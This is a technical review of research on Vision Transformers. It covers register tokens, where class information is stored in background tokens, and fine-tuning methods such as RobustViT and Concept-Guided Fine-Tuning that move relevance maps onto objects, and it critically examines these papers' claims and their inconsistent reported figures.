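Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that some background tokens store information about the whole image. In large ViTs, a few tokens have norms (vector lengths) about ten times those of the others. In a 40-layer model trained with DINOv2, 2.4% of tokens had these high norms. They stood out from about layer 15 onwards, and only after a third of the training. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in plain areas of background.

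To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on a single token from each image.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Bird species (CUB) | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Car model (Stanford Cars) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
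| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

A high-norm token from a patch of empty sky can identify the bird in a photo almost as well as the class token, but it contains less information about its own position and pixels than an ordinary patch token does. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns which patches are redundant and reuses their tokens as storage.

They then added registers, extra learnable tokens that don't correspond to any image patch, and retrained the models. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (it rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2 and stayed the same for DeiT-III). Registers helped most with finding objects without labels. One method's success rate on a standard set of photographs rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 features, although it fell slightly with OpenCLIP features.

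Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, tested the storage explanation by intervening in trained models. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active just before the high norms appeared. The researchers could move the high norms to any patch by copying the strongest activation of such neurons to that patch's token and setting it to zero elsewhere. Moving the high norms to an added token that started as a vector of zeros left zero-shot ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. When they instead set the activations to zero everywhere, accuracy fell by about 20%.

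So the network needs these activations, but they don't have to be on background patches. However, Jiang and colleagues also report that a bias in the attention layer can replace the token, so part of the loss may come from removing a constant that the attention layers rely on, not from losing information about the image.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), a replication, found that the pattern is less uniform than the original paper suggested. High-norm tokens also appeared in small models, including DeiT-III-Small and OpenCLIP ViT-B. In DINOv2's large model, the class token attended very strongly to some patches that did not have a high norm. So a bright spot on an attention map is not always one of the storage tokens that Darcet and colleagues described.

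### Clean attention maps can still mislead

Registers remove the bright spots from attention maps, but the cleaner maps do not necessarily show where the class token gets its information. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, examined the last attention layer of four DINOv2 models with registers. The attention output for the class token is a sum of two parts:

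$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

An attention map shows only the weights $a_i$ in the patch part of the output. Lappe and Giese removed each part in turn and checked whether the remaining output still placed the same images close together. In the small and base models, the patch part alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. In the giant model it did not, and the register part came closer. For one image, the patch part of the giant model's output had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, so the clean attention map revealed almost nothing about that output.

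The giant model showed a similar separation without registers. Its class token was close to its final value before the last layer, and the skip connection carried that value forward, so the patches contributed little in that layer. The class token must still have gotten its information from the patches in earlier layers, but a map of the last layer does not show this.

Lappe and Giese also resolved a disagreement about whether high-norm tokens contain any image-specific information. The giant model's highest-norm register was nearly the same for every image, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. But a few very large components dominate that figure, and the network rescales the token before attention uses it. The smaller components can still differ between images.

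### Patch scores and "lazy aggregation"

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are only one symptom of a more general tendency to keep class information in background tokens. They measure this tendency with a patch score, the cosine similarity between the final token of a patch and the class token:

$$S_p = \frac{x_{\text{patch}} \cdot Q_{\text{CLS}}}{\lVert x_{\text{patch}} \rVert_2 \, \lVert Q_{\text{CLS}} \rVert_2}$$

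For convolutional networks, the average of all the patch features replaces the class token. The Point-in-Box score is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box around the object. Shi and colleagues computed it on ImageNet validation images with a single annotated object. The last column in the table shows a remedy described below.

| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers | ViT with selective pooling |
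|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 | 55.1 |
| DINO, no labels | 71.1 | 45.3 | – | 69.7 |
| Images and captions | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 50.1 |

Registers removed the high norms but did not improve the Point-in-Box score. The DINO model scored poorly even though it had no high-norm tokens. High norms therefore can't be the only reason that the patch that best matches the class token often lies outside the object.

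The scores are hard to interpret without a chance level. The probability that a random patch falls inside the box equals the box's share of the image area, and more than a fifth of ImageNet validation images have a box covering over four fifths of the image. A score of 42.7 may therefore be close to chance. The comparison with ResNets also reflects a difference in architecture, because features in a convolutional network stay more closely tied to their locations.

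Shi and colleagues attribute the low scores to what they call lazy aggregation. Image labels don't specify where the object is, and most tokens belong to the background. With global attention, information about the object can spread into the background tokens, and the class token can collect it there. They suggest this is the easiest way for the network to reduce its loss early in training.

To see when the pattern arises, Shi and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 with the same settings. The ViT's classification accuracy rose steadily, but its Point-in-Box score rose only from about 0.42 to 0.44 and stayed below the ResNet's throughout. They conclude that the class token favours the background from the start. However, the score would also stay almost flat if the highest-scoring patch started in a roughly random place and training did little to move it.

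### What the masking probe shows

Shi and colleagues then masked the highest-scoring patches in the input image, most of them background, and ran a trained ViT-B/16 again. Accuracy did not fall even with 70% of the patches masked, and in some cases it rose by 1.2 points. When they masked the lowest-scoring patches instead, accuracy fell by as much as 60 points.

Storage in background tokens explains these results better than dependence on background pixels does. The patch score is based on tokens at the end of the network, whereas the mask changes pixels at the start. If the ViT had needed the scenery to classify these images, masking most of the high-scoring patches should have lowered its accuracy. The evidence it needed was in the low-scoring patches, mainly on the object, and attention had apparently spread it to the background tokens by the last layer. Masking a patch's pixels leaves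 its token in the sequence, so the network could still use that token for storage. The experiments by Jiang and colleagues show that this is possible, since the token they added had no pixels.

Shi and colleagues describe this spread of object information, but in their abstract they make the stronger claim that a ViT uses "semantically irrelevant background patches as shortcuts to represent global semantics". They also cite the masking result to show that the network relies on background evidence, although the result is evidence against this. Keeping information about a duck in the token of a lake patch is not a shortcut in the usual sense, because the prediction can stay correct when the lake is replaced by a forest.

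The masking probe doesn't rule out background shortcuts either. It only removes the background, and a network may cope with a missing background but not a misleading one. On ImageNet-9, for example, the ResNet-50 did worse on random backgrounds than on black ones. The mask may also help the network, because the patches that remain roughly outline the object.

### Larger patches and smaller attention windows

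Shi and colleagues tested the two suspected causes of lazy aggregation separately. To reduce the share of background tokens, they trained a ViT-Base with 28×28-pixel patches instead of 16×16. The share fell by about 10%, and the Point-in-Box score rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but accuracy dropped from 62% to 55%. Larger patches also make the grid coarser, which could change the score even if the network used the same evidence.

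A better Point-in-Box score doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies less on the background, because larger patches were associated with lower relative foreground sensitivity in the noise tests by Moayeri and colleagues. The two studies used different models and patch sizes, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but one measure can't replace the other.

In the other experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a ViT-Small in which some or all layers allowed attention only within small windows.

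| Layers with windowed attention | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1 |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7% | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8 |

Restricting long-range attention in every layer raised the Point-in-Box score by almost ten points but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The higher score supports the idea that long-range attention spreads object information into the background, while the drop in accuracy shows that it also helps classification.

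### Why local attention made Waterbirds harder

Ghosal and colleagues also restricted attention, but their results seem to show the opposite. They took a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned with global attention and, only at test time, stopped each patch from attending to patches beyond a given distance. The class token could still attend to every patch. Shortening the distance lowered both worst-group accuracy and consistency (the share of correct predictions that stay correct when the background changes). At a distance of 2, the model misclassified every image in the smallest group. They concluded that global attention makes ViTs more robust to spurious correlations.

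The two studies differ in intervention and measure. Shi and colleagues trained networks with local attention, so the weights could adapt, and recorded where the highest-scoring patch was. Ghosal and colleagues changed a network that was already trained, so its later layers received tokens unlike any they were trained on. Such a change can be expected to reduce accuracy somewhat even if global attention has no special role in robustness.

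Consistency fell, so the damaged network was not just answering "landbird" for every image. A network that did so would also fail on all the waterbirds on land, but its answers would not change with the background, so its consistency would be 100%. The damaged network may instead have followed the background more closely or made more random errors, for example.

Both results could be explained if the model stores information about the bird in background tokens. The class token in the fine-tuned model would have learned to collect this information from tokens all over the image. If long-range attention between patches is turned off at test time, the lake tokens no longer receive information about the bird, but the class token still attends to them, so it receives more information about the lake and less about the bird. A network trained with local attention can instead learn to collect information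 from the bird's own tokens. Neither study tested this explanation.

Kang and colleagues, who developed the OAMixer method, come closer to testing whether local attention during training reduces background reliance. In experiments on ImageNet-9, they replaced the attention layers of a small transformer, DeiT-T, with two designs that favour nearby patches. The background gap was 23.75 points with ordinary attention, 23.93 with ConViT layers and 24.94 with CoAtNet layers. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by 6 to 7 points, but accuracy on suitable backgrounds rose by about as much. In the larger DeiT-S, ConViT layers narrowed the gap by 1.4 points. Favouring nearby patches improved these networks' accuracy overall but had little consistent effect on the gap.

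Researchers could test directly whether lazy aggregation causes background shortcuts by training the same ViT with global and with windowed attention, using the same images and matching ordinary accuracy as closely as possible. They would then fine-tune both models on Waterbirds and measure their Point-in-Box scores, worst-group accuracy and consistency. If the windowed model had a higher Point-in-Box score but no better worst-group accuracy, the score would mainly indicate where the network stores information. If the windowed model did better on both measures, lazy aggregation would be a more plausible cause.

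Swapping lake tokens between two images late in a single trained network could test the storage explanation. The images would show a waterbird and a landbird of the same size and shape on exactly the same lake. Since the lake pixels are identical, any change in the prediction must come from information about the bird that the lake tokens have absorbed.

### Collecting information from selected patches

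LaSt-ViT, the remedy that Shi and colleagues propose, changes how the network forms its final image vector. It works as follows:

1. Treat the numbers in each patch token as a signal, and smooth this signal with a Fourier transform that weakens the high frequencies. Call the original value in channel $j$ of patch $i$ $x_{ij}$ and the smoothed value $\hat x_{ij}$.
2. Give each value a stability score, which is high if smoothing hardly changes it:

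$$S_{ij} = \frac{\hat x_{ij}}{|\hat x_{ij} - x_{ij}| + \varepsilon}$$

3. For each channel, average the values of the $K$ patches with the highest scores. These averages form the vector that the network uses for classification.

Shi and colleagues assume that object tokens vary more smoothly across channels than background tokens do. In an ordinary ViT, the order of the channels is arbitrary, so smoothness along it means little. The method may still work because the network trains with it and can learn a channel order that fits the assumption.

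Selective pooling raised Point-in-Box scores under all three types of training, although the label-trained ViT still scored 13 points below the ResNet. Selective pooling also improved the labelling of image regions. On the VOC photographs, average overlap with the correct regions rose from 49.0% to 75.0% for a CLIP ViT-B/16 and from 17.1% to 72.4% for a ViT-L/14. In object detection with a frozen ViT-B/16, precision on classes the detector had not been trained on rose from 17.5% to 33.3%.

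A comparison of pooling methods in a caption-trained ViT-B/16 shows where the improvement comes from.

| Pooling method | ImageNet accuracy | Region overlap, VOC | Region overlap, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8% | 10.7% | 3.3% |
| Maximum over all patches | 53.1% | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| Selective, 49 patches per channel | 55.8% | 75.8% | 18.5% |
| Selective, 98 patches per channel | 56.2% | 75.9% | 18.0% |
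| Average over all 196 patches | 55.3% | 13.5% | 4.8% |

Taking the maximum, which involves no Fourier transform, provides most of the gain on VOC and more than half on COCO. The stability score adds a smaller improvement and avoids the loss of ImageNet accuracy. A network can be much better at locating objects without being better at classifying them. In a label-trained ViT-B/32, selecting 7 of 49 patches instead of averaging them all roughly doubled success at locating objects on one dataset (32.1% against 15.8%), while classification accuracy stayed almost the same (64.8% against 64.9%).

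The paper reports gains on 12 benchmarks for segmentation, detection and object discovery. None of them places objects on misleading backgrounds, so the results don't show whether LaSt-ViT relies less on backgrounds.

### Figure and ground

Background tokens can contain information about the object, but patch tokens still record which parts of the image belong to it. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested this in 25 pretrained ViTs by training linear probes to classify each token as figure (the main object) or ground (its surroundings), excluding patches that contained both. On new photographs, the best probe classified 98.2% of patches correctly. Probes on untrained networks did much worse, so the distinction comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

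The researchers filled the object and background with random textures or colours to test whether the probes depended on texture. Accuracy stayed the same for several models. It fell substantially for most models trained to recognise objects, except DeiT-III, but was still higher than guessing from position alone. In tests with artificial shapes, the probes tended to label a region as figure if its surroundings enclosed it or if it bulged outwards. They showed no clear preference for symmetrical regions.

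In most models, the information was easiest to read in the middle layers. A ViT can therefore tell a bird from the lake by shape and still use the lake to decide what kind of bird it is. The researchers note that their probes don't show how the network uses this information in recognition.

### Architectural changes

OAMixer tries to make use of the division between object and background by limiting how much their tokens mix. It needs a label vector $y_i$ for each patch, which another model supplies without human annotation. From these labels it computes a mask and uses it to adjust the attention weights:

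$$M_{ij} = \exp(-\kappa\, d(y_i, y_j)), \qquad \tilde A_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}A_{ij}}{\sum_k M_{ik}A_{ik}}$$

$d$ is the distance between two labels, and each layer learns its own mask strength $\kappa$. In DeiT-S, $\kappa$ averaged 1.57 in the first quarter of the layers. At that strength, the mask multiplies the attention weight between a duck patch and a lake patch with $d = 1$ by 0.21 before the weights are rescaled. In the last quarter, $\kappa$ was 0.29 and the factor was 0.75, so the tokens mixed more freely. The mask does not reduce the class token's attention to any patch.

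Kang and colleagues also tested token labelling, in which the same patch labels serve as extra training targets. The table shows the background gap on ImageNet-9 in percentage points.

| Network | Ordinary training | OAMixer | Token labelling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 23.75 | 21.85 | 22.79 | 17.56 |
| DeiT-S | 23.39 | 21.70 | 20.07 | 14.86 |

OAMixer alone narrowed the gap by less than two points, but combining it with token labelling narrowed it by 6 to 9. Kang and colleagues write that token labelling does not improve robustness to backgrounds, yet in DeiT-S it narrowed the gap more than OAMixer did. The patch labels came from a network trained on all of ImageNet, while the small transformers were trained only on ImageNet-9. Some of the improvement may come from the labelling network's extra training data rather than from separating the tokens.

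*SVD-ViT* (Murata and Hotta, 2026) replaces the class token with a few new tokens. It arranges the existing tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$ and uses singular value decomposition to find the patterns across the image that account for most of the variation. Projecting the tokens onto the leading patterns $U_n$ gives the new tokens, $U_n^\top X$, which later layers use for classification. The method assumes that the object varies more than its surroundings. Murata and Hotta acknowledge that a complex background or high-norm tokens in deep layers can dominate the leading patterns, and they add learned components to select the useful ones.

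The best of twelve variants raised accuracy from 84.5% to 87.0% on CUB and from 77.9% to 80.7% on aircraft models. The paper measures ordinary accuracy on all five test sets. The birds in CUB appear in their natural surroundings, so a model could make this gain while using the scenery as much as before.

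## Does training a model to place relevance on the object make it more robust?

Training can move a network's relevance maps onto the object without changing the architecture. Methods for doing this add a loss term that penalizes relevance on the background. They have raised accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but it is less clear whether the gains come from predictions depending less on background pixels. A network can learn to produce a different map while still relying on the same evidence.

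### Penalising gradients on the background

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed the idea in 2017 under the name Right for the Right Reasons (RRR). They explained a prediction by its input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Let $\bar S$ be a mask that is 1 on the background and 0 on the object, and let $p_k$ be the probability of class $k$ for image $x$. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, write the RRR penalty, and that of a later method called GradMask, as

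$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR}} = \left(\frac{\partial \sum_k \log p_k}{\partial x}\cdot \bar S\right)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{GradMask}} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x}\cdot \bar S\right\rVert_2$$

where $\hat y$ is the output for the correct class. Both methods also keep the usual cross-entropy loss on the labels.

With two classes, the RRR penalty is zero on images where the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, even if the evidence for both classes comes from the background. This is because the derivative of $\log p + \log(1-p)$ with respect to the difference between the two class scores is $1 - 2p$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$.

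A more general weakness is that a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a network detects water with a unit that outputs 0 for forest backgrounds and 1 for lake backgrounds, with a steep rise in between. Ordinary pictures of forests and lakes lie on the flat parts, so the gradient on the background and the penalty are both close to zero. Replacing the lake with a forest would still change the unit's output from 1 to 0. Training can therefore reduce a gradient penalty by flattening the network's response around each training image, without removing its dependence on the background.

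Gradients are also less stable in transformers than in convolutional networks, according to Chefer and colleagues. When they applied RRR and GradMask to ViTs, they had to tune the loss weights or learning rate separately for each model and struggled to get the background loss to converge. Later methods replaced the input gradient with relevance maps designed for transformers.

### Relevance propagation on a small example

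Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of one class and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that produced it. For a layer that computes weighted sums, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

where $x_i$ is input $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight in output $j$, and $R_j$ the relevance that has arrived at output $j$.

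A unit might have two inputs, a beak input with value 2 and weight 3, and a water input with value 4 and weight 0.5. Their contributions are 6 and 2, so the output is 8. If the unit receives a relevance of 8, LRP gives 6 to the beak and 2 to the water. The gradients are the weights, 3 and 0.5, and would be the same if the picture contained no water.

AttnLRP extends the method to transformers. Elisha and colleagues describe its attention step as

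$$R_i^{(\ell-1)} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}^{(\ell)} R_j^{(\ell)}}{\sum_k A_{kj}^{(\ell)} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight of input token $i$ in output token $j$ (the earlier attention formula has the indices in the opposite order), and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

In the earlier example, the class token draws 90% from the lake tokens and 10% from the duck tokens, and the lake tokens had drawn 30% from the duck. If the class score is 10, LRP assigns 9 units to the lake tokens and 1 to the duck tokens. One layer further back, 2.7 of the lake's 9 units return to the duck. If the duck tokens had attended only to each other, the duck ends up with 3.7 units and the lake with 6.3. An attention map of the last layer would have given the lake 90%. LRP partly corrects this because it follows information about the duck that the network had stored in background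 tokens.

The relevance still adds up to 10, as it does at every layer. Elisha and colleagues argue that this conservation property means LRP maps faithfully redistribute the prediction. Conservation is a useful check, but many different maps satisfy it. A map that gave 5 units each to the duck and the lake would also add up to 10, as would one that gave all 10 to the lake. Only changing the image can show which division matches the network's behaviour.

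### RobustViT: three loss terms and 1,500 images

Chefer and colleagues called their method RobustViT. It fine-tunes an ImageNet classifier with a relevance map based on attention and gradients, not on LRP. For each attention layer, they multiply the attention weights by the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. They then combine the layers:

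$$\bar A = \text{mean over heads of } (\nabla A \odot A)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the class token's row in the final $R$ gives one value per patch. Because the method drops negative products, the map shows evidence for a class but not against it. If a forest lowers the "waterbird" score of a duck on land, the map for "waterbird" may show little of that effect.

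With $S$ as the object mask and $f(x)$ as the network's output, the three loss terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}} = \text{MSE}(R \odot \bar S,\, 0), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}} = \text{MSE}(R \odot S,\, 1), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \text{CE}(f(x),\, \arg\max f(x))$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and CE the cross-entropy. The first term lowers relevance on the background and the second raises it on the object. The third keeps accuracy from collapsing by making the network more confident in the class it already predicts, whether or not that class is correct. The total is

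$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,(2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}}) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

The object term has a small weight because a larger one would push all parts of the object towards equal relevance, even though a beak may matter more than a patch of plain feathers.

Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned seven networks: two original ViTs, two DeiTs and three ViTs trained with heavier augmentation and regularisation (AugReg). Each network made 50 passes through 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. The masks came either from human annotators or from TokenCut, which finds objects using the features of a self-supervised ViT.

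| Test set | ViT-B before | ViT-B, human masks | ViT-B, automatic masks | Average change in seven models, human masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.5% | 80.3% | 80.4% | −0.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.1% | 70.0% | 69.8% | −0.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.0% | 24.1% | 23.0% | +5.8 |
| ObjectNet | 35.1% | 42.2% | 40.8% | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8% | 36.3% | 35.4% | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4% | 36.2% | 35.8% | +0.9 |

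The tendency of OOD accuracy to rise with ordinary accuracy can't explain these gains, since ImageNet accuracy fell slightly while ObjectNet accuracy rose. The gains also exceed the variation between runs. Across three random choices of the 500 classes, ViT-B averaged 23.6% on ImageNet-A, with a standard deviation of 0.7. RRR and GradMask, fine-tuned on the same kind of data, reached 18.9% and 17.5%, though the difficulty of tuning them may have lowered their scores.

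Fine-tuning used 500 classes, and accuracy improved as much on the classes left out. For ViT-B, ImageNet-A accuracy rose from 14.8% to 22.9% on the classes used and from 17.2% to 25.3% on the rest. The network had therefore learned more than the features of those 500 classes. Accuracy fell on some individual classes, especially those whose objects tend to sit in the background or need context to be recognized. In several pictures of pool tables, for example, the fine-tuned network named another object in the foreground.

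None of these tests isolates the background. ViT-B also gained 7.1 points on SI-Score's rotated objects, 5.4 on the size set and 5.3 on the position set. ObjectNet varies rotation as well as rooms, so the 7.1-point gain there may come partly from better recognition of objects at odd angles. A narrower background gap on ImageNet-9 would be better evidence, but Chefer and colleagues did not measure that gap.

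The experiments with one loss term removed also do not establish what caused the gains. Without the background term, ViT-B still scored 39.7% on ObjectNet, keeping 4.6 of the 7.1 points gained. Direct suppression of background relevance was therefore not responsible for the whole gain, though the object term was still active and may have shifted relevance away from the background indirectly. The background term mattered more on ImageNet-A, where only 3.1 of the 8.1 points remained without it. Using the true labels instead of the network's own predictions lowered the ImageNet-A score from 24.1% to 21.5%, so boosting confidence contributes something too. A run with only the confidence term would show how much it can do by itself.

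### Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning

Elisha and colleagues released a successor, Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning (CFT), in March 2026. They argue that a mask of the whole object is too coarse, because recognising a bird depends on parts such as its beak and wings. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for visual concepts that distinguish each class, such as "long beak" and "wings".
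2. Search for each concept in 30 images of the class with Grounded-SAM, which combines one model that finds a described thing with another that outlines it.
3. Keep concepts found in at least 15% of those images, and check that the outlined regions overlap sufficiently with the object (at least 20%). This left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes, or nearly four per class.
4. For each training image, outline all its class's concepts and merge the outlines into one mask $S$. A concept that is absent from the image adds nothing.
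5. Compute the relevance map with AttnLRP, raise it inside the mask and lower it outside.

Writing $R_p$ for the relevance at position $p$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the two relevance terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{p \text{ inside } S}\,\ln\frac{1}{R_p}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{p \text{ outside } S}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-R_p}$$

and the total loss is

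$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,(0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} + 1.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

In the second term, a patch with a relevance of 0.9 contributes 2.30, while one with a relevance of 0.1 contributes only 0.11. The last term is the same as in RobustViT. Elisha and colleagues call it a consistency loss that keeps the outputs close to those of the original model, but the formula uses only the current prediction. If fine-tuning changes a prediction, this term reinforces the new one.

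The setup follows RobustViT, with three images from each of 500 classes, 50 passes and batches of eight. These 1,500 images don't include the 15,000 (30 per class) used in the earlier search for concepts. Nobody has to annotate the training images by hand, but the quality of the masks depends on the models that produce them. Elisha and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini occasionally proposes things that can't be outlined (such as "aggressive behaviour" for a lion) and that Grounded-SAM more often misses parts covering less than 2% of the image.

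The concepts may also include scenery. Elisha and colleagues give a branch for a lorikeet and water for a duck as examples of useful context. If the mask for ducks included water, fine-tuning would raise the relevance of a feature that is spurious in Waterbirds. The method can therefore correct a shortcut only if the language model and the filter leave that shortcut out of the mask.

### Tables that disagree

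The size of CFT's benefit differs between the paper's tables. The figures below are all for ViT-B before and after fine-tuning with the complete method.

| Test set | Main results | Comparison of masks | Removal of loss terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.41 → 81.35 | 81.53 → 82.57 | 81.53 → 82.57 |
| ImageNet-A | 13.26 → 27.76 | 16.09 → 26.05 | 16.09 → 24.11 |
| ObjectNet | 33.26 → 54.28 | 35.12 → 42.29 | 35.12 → 42.29 |
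| ImageNet-R | 30.26 → 48.47 | 33.81 → 36.69 | 33.81 → 36.34 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.49 → 37.06 | 35.47 → 36.28 | 35.47 → 36.28 |

The gain on ObjectNet is 21 points in the main results and 7 in the other two tables. The corresponding gains on ImageNet-R are 18 points and about 3.

Elisha and colleagues don't explain why the ImageNet-A score appears as 27.76, 26.05 and 24.11. Their main results are averages over five random choices of the 500 classes, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points for ViT-B on ImageNet-A. The two lower scores are 12 and 26 standard deviations below the average, so the choice of classes can't account for them, or for the original network having two scores before any fine-tuning. Different pretrained weights or image processing could explain the differences, but the paper mentions neither.

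In the test on held-out classes, fine-tuning raised ImageNet-A accuracy, averaged over four networks, by 7.3 points on the classes it used and 8.0 on the others. ObjectNet accuracy rose by 6.1 and 6.5 points. These gains resemble RobustViT's and suggest, as before, that the effect is not specific to the training classes. But ViT-B's fine-tuned ImageNet-A scores on the two sets of classes, 22.95% and 25.43%, also conflict with its score of 27.76% over all classes, which should lie between them.

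In the main results, the four fine-tuned networks (ViT-B, DINOv2, DeiT-III and the convolutional ConvNeXt-V2) also have nearly identical scores, between 27.71% and 27.93% on ImageNet-A and between 53.89% and 54.28% on ObjectNet, although their ImageNet accuracies range from 81% to 87%. The paper does not comment on this. In the test on held-out classes, however, ConvNeXt-V2 scores six to ten points higher than ViT-B on ImageNet-A. ViT-B's original accuracies in the main results are also odd, because those on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and the three SI-Score sets all end in .26, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

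Some of the figures also match those that Chefer and colleagues had published for other models. In the table of held-out classes, all 24 accuracies for ConvNeXt-V2 before fine-tuning are within 0.1 points of those in the RobustViT paper for an AugReg ViT-B. A convolutional network and a transformer are unlikely to have such similar accuracies on every test, so at least one set of figures is probably attached to the wrong model. Ten of the twelve fine-tuned accuracies for ViT-B on the training classes match as well, although the two methods use different maps, masks and losses.

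Because of these conflicts, CFT's reported gains need to be checked with an independent rerun, which the public code should make possible. The conflicts don't show that CFT fails, but RobustViT's gains of about 5 to 6 points are a safer estimate of what this kind of fine-tuning can do.

### Do the object's parts matter?

Elisha and colleagues tested their main idea by replacing the part masks with masks of the whole object. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B scored 26.05% with part masks and 24.12% with object masks. The difference was 0.6 points on ObjectNet and 0.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. The differences were similar for DINOv2, at 2.0 points on ImageNet-A and 0.5 on ImageNet-Sketch. Most of the improvement over the original network therefore came from directing relevance to the object, rather than from singling out its parts.

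Even the two-point advantage on ImageNet-A is uncertain. The table on loss terms gives 24.11% for the same ViT-B with part masks, which would eliminate the advantage. Part masks did better on ordinary ImageNet images, at 82.57% compared with 80.25%, whichever table one uses.

The other comparisons within CFT give some idea of which parts of the method matter. Removing the penalty outside the mask lowered accuracy from 24.11% to 19.14% on ImageNet-A, but only from 42.29% to 41.70% on ObjectNet. Removing the consistency loss lowered ImageNet-A accuracy to 17.96%. With Grad-CAM in place of AttnLRP, ViT-B still scored 25.88% on ImageNet-A, compared with 27.82% with AttnLRP. The difference was larger on ImageNet-R, where ViT-B scored 43.32% with Grad-CAM and 48.54% with AttnLRP.

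Fine-tuning with Grad-CAM maps produced most of the same gain on ImageNet-A, even though Grad-CAM agreed poorly with token removal in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that fine-tuning works because the map accurately reflects the network's reasoning. A rough signal about where the object is may be enough, or the gain may come partly from other effects of fine-tuning.

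Both methods improve the relevance maps. The share of pixels that ViT-B's map correctly assigned to object or background rose from 76.3% to 82.1% with RobustViT and from 72.2% to 80.3% with CFT. This confirms that the training achieved what the loss rewards, but it is not independent evidence about the prediction.

### A test with planted shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether networks with better relevance maps also behave differently. They pasted small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained networks to name the item. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background photograph, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. A further test set assigned the shortcuts at random, so they no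 longer helped identify the item.

They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet. Four objectives used the known outline of the clothing in different ways. In the table, $x_e$ is the image with a plain background, $x_u$ is the image with the object covered, $E$ is the object mask, and $\xi$ is the relevance map, here the input gradient.

| Objective | Term added to the loss | Intended effect |
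|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $\text{CE}(f(x_e), y)$ | Correct answer from the object alone |
| Uncertainty | $\text{KL}(f(x_u), \text{uniform})$ | No confident answer without the object |
| Invariance | $\lVert \xi \odot (1-E)\rVert_1$ | No relevance outside the object |
| Alignment | $1 - \cos(\xi, E)$ | A map shaped like the object |

The first two change the training images. The other two change the map, as RRR, RobustViT and CFT do. Dembinsky and colleagues tried five weights for each term, with five random seeds each, and trained the network without guidance on ten seeds.

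Sufficiency made the network most robust, raising accuracy on random cues by up to 4.8 points on average, while the two objectives that act on the relevance map raised it by at most 1.6. Those two objectives raised the share of relevance inside the object's outline by up to 14 points on average, much more than Sufficiency did.

To measure reliance more directly, the researchers tested each network on the object without the cue and on the cue without the object, then subtracted the second accuracy from the first. Sufficiency again produced the clearest shift towards the object, mainly for corner squares and for backgrounds that usually matched the class. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the object and remains when the background is removed.

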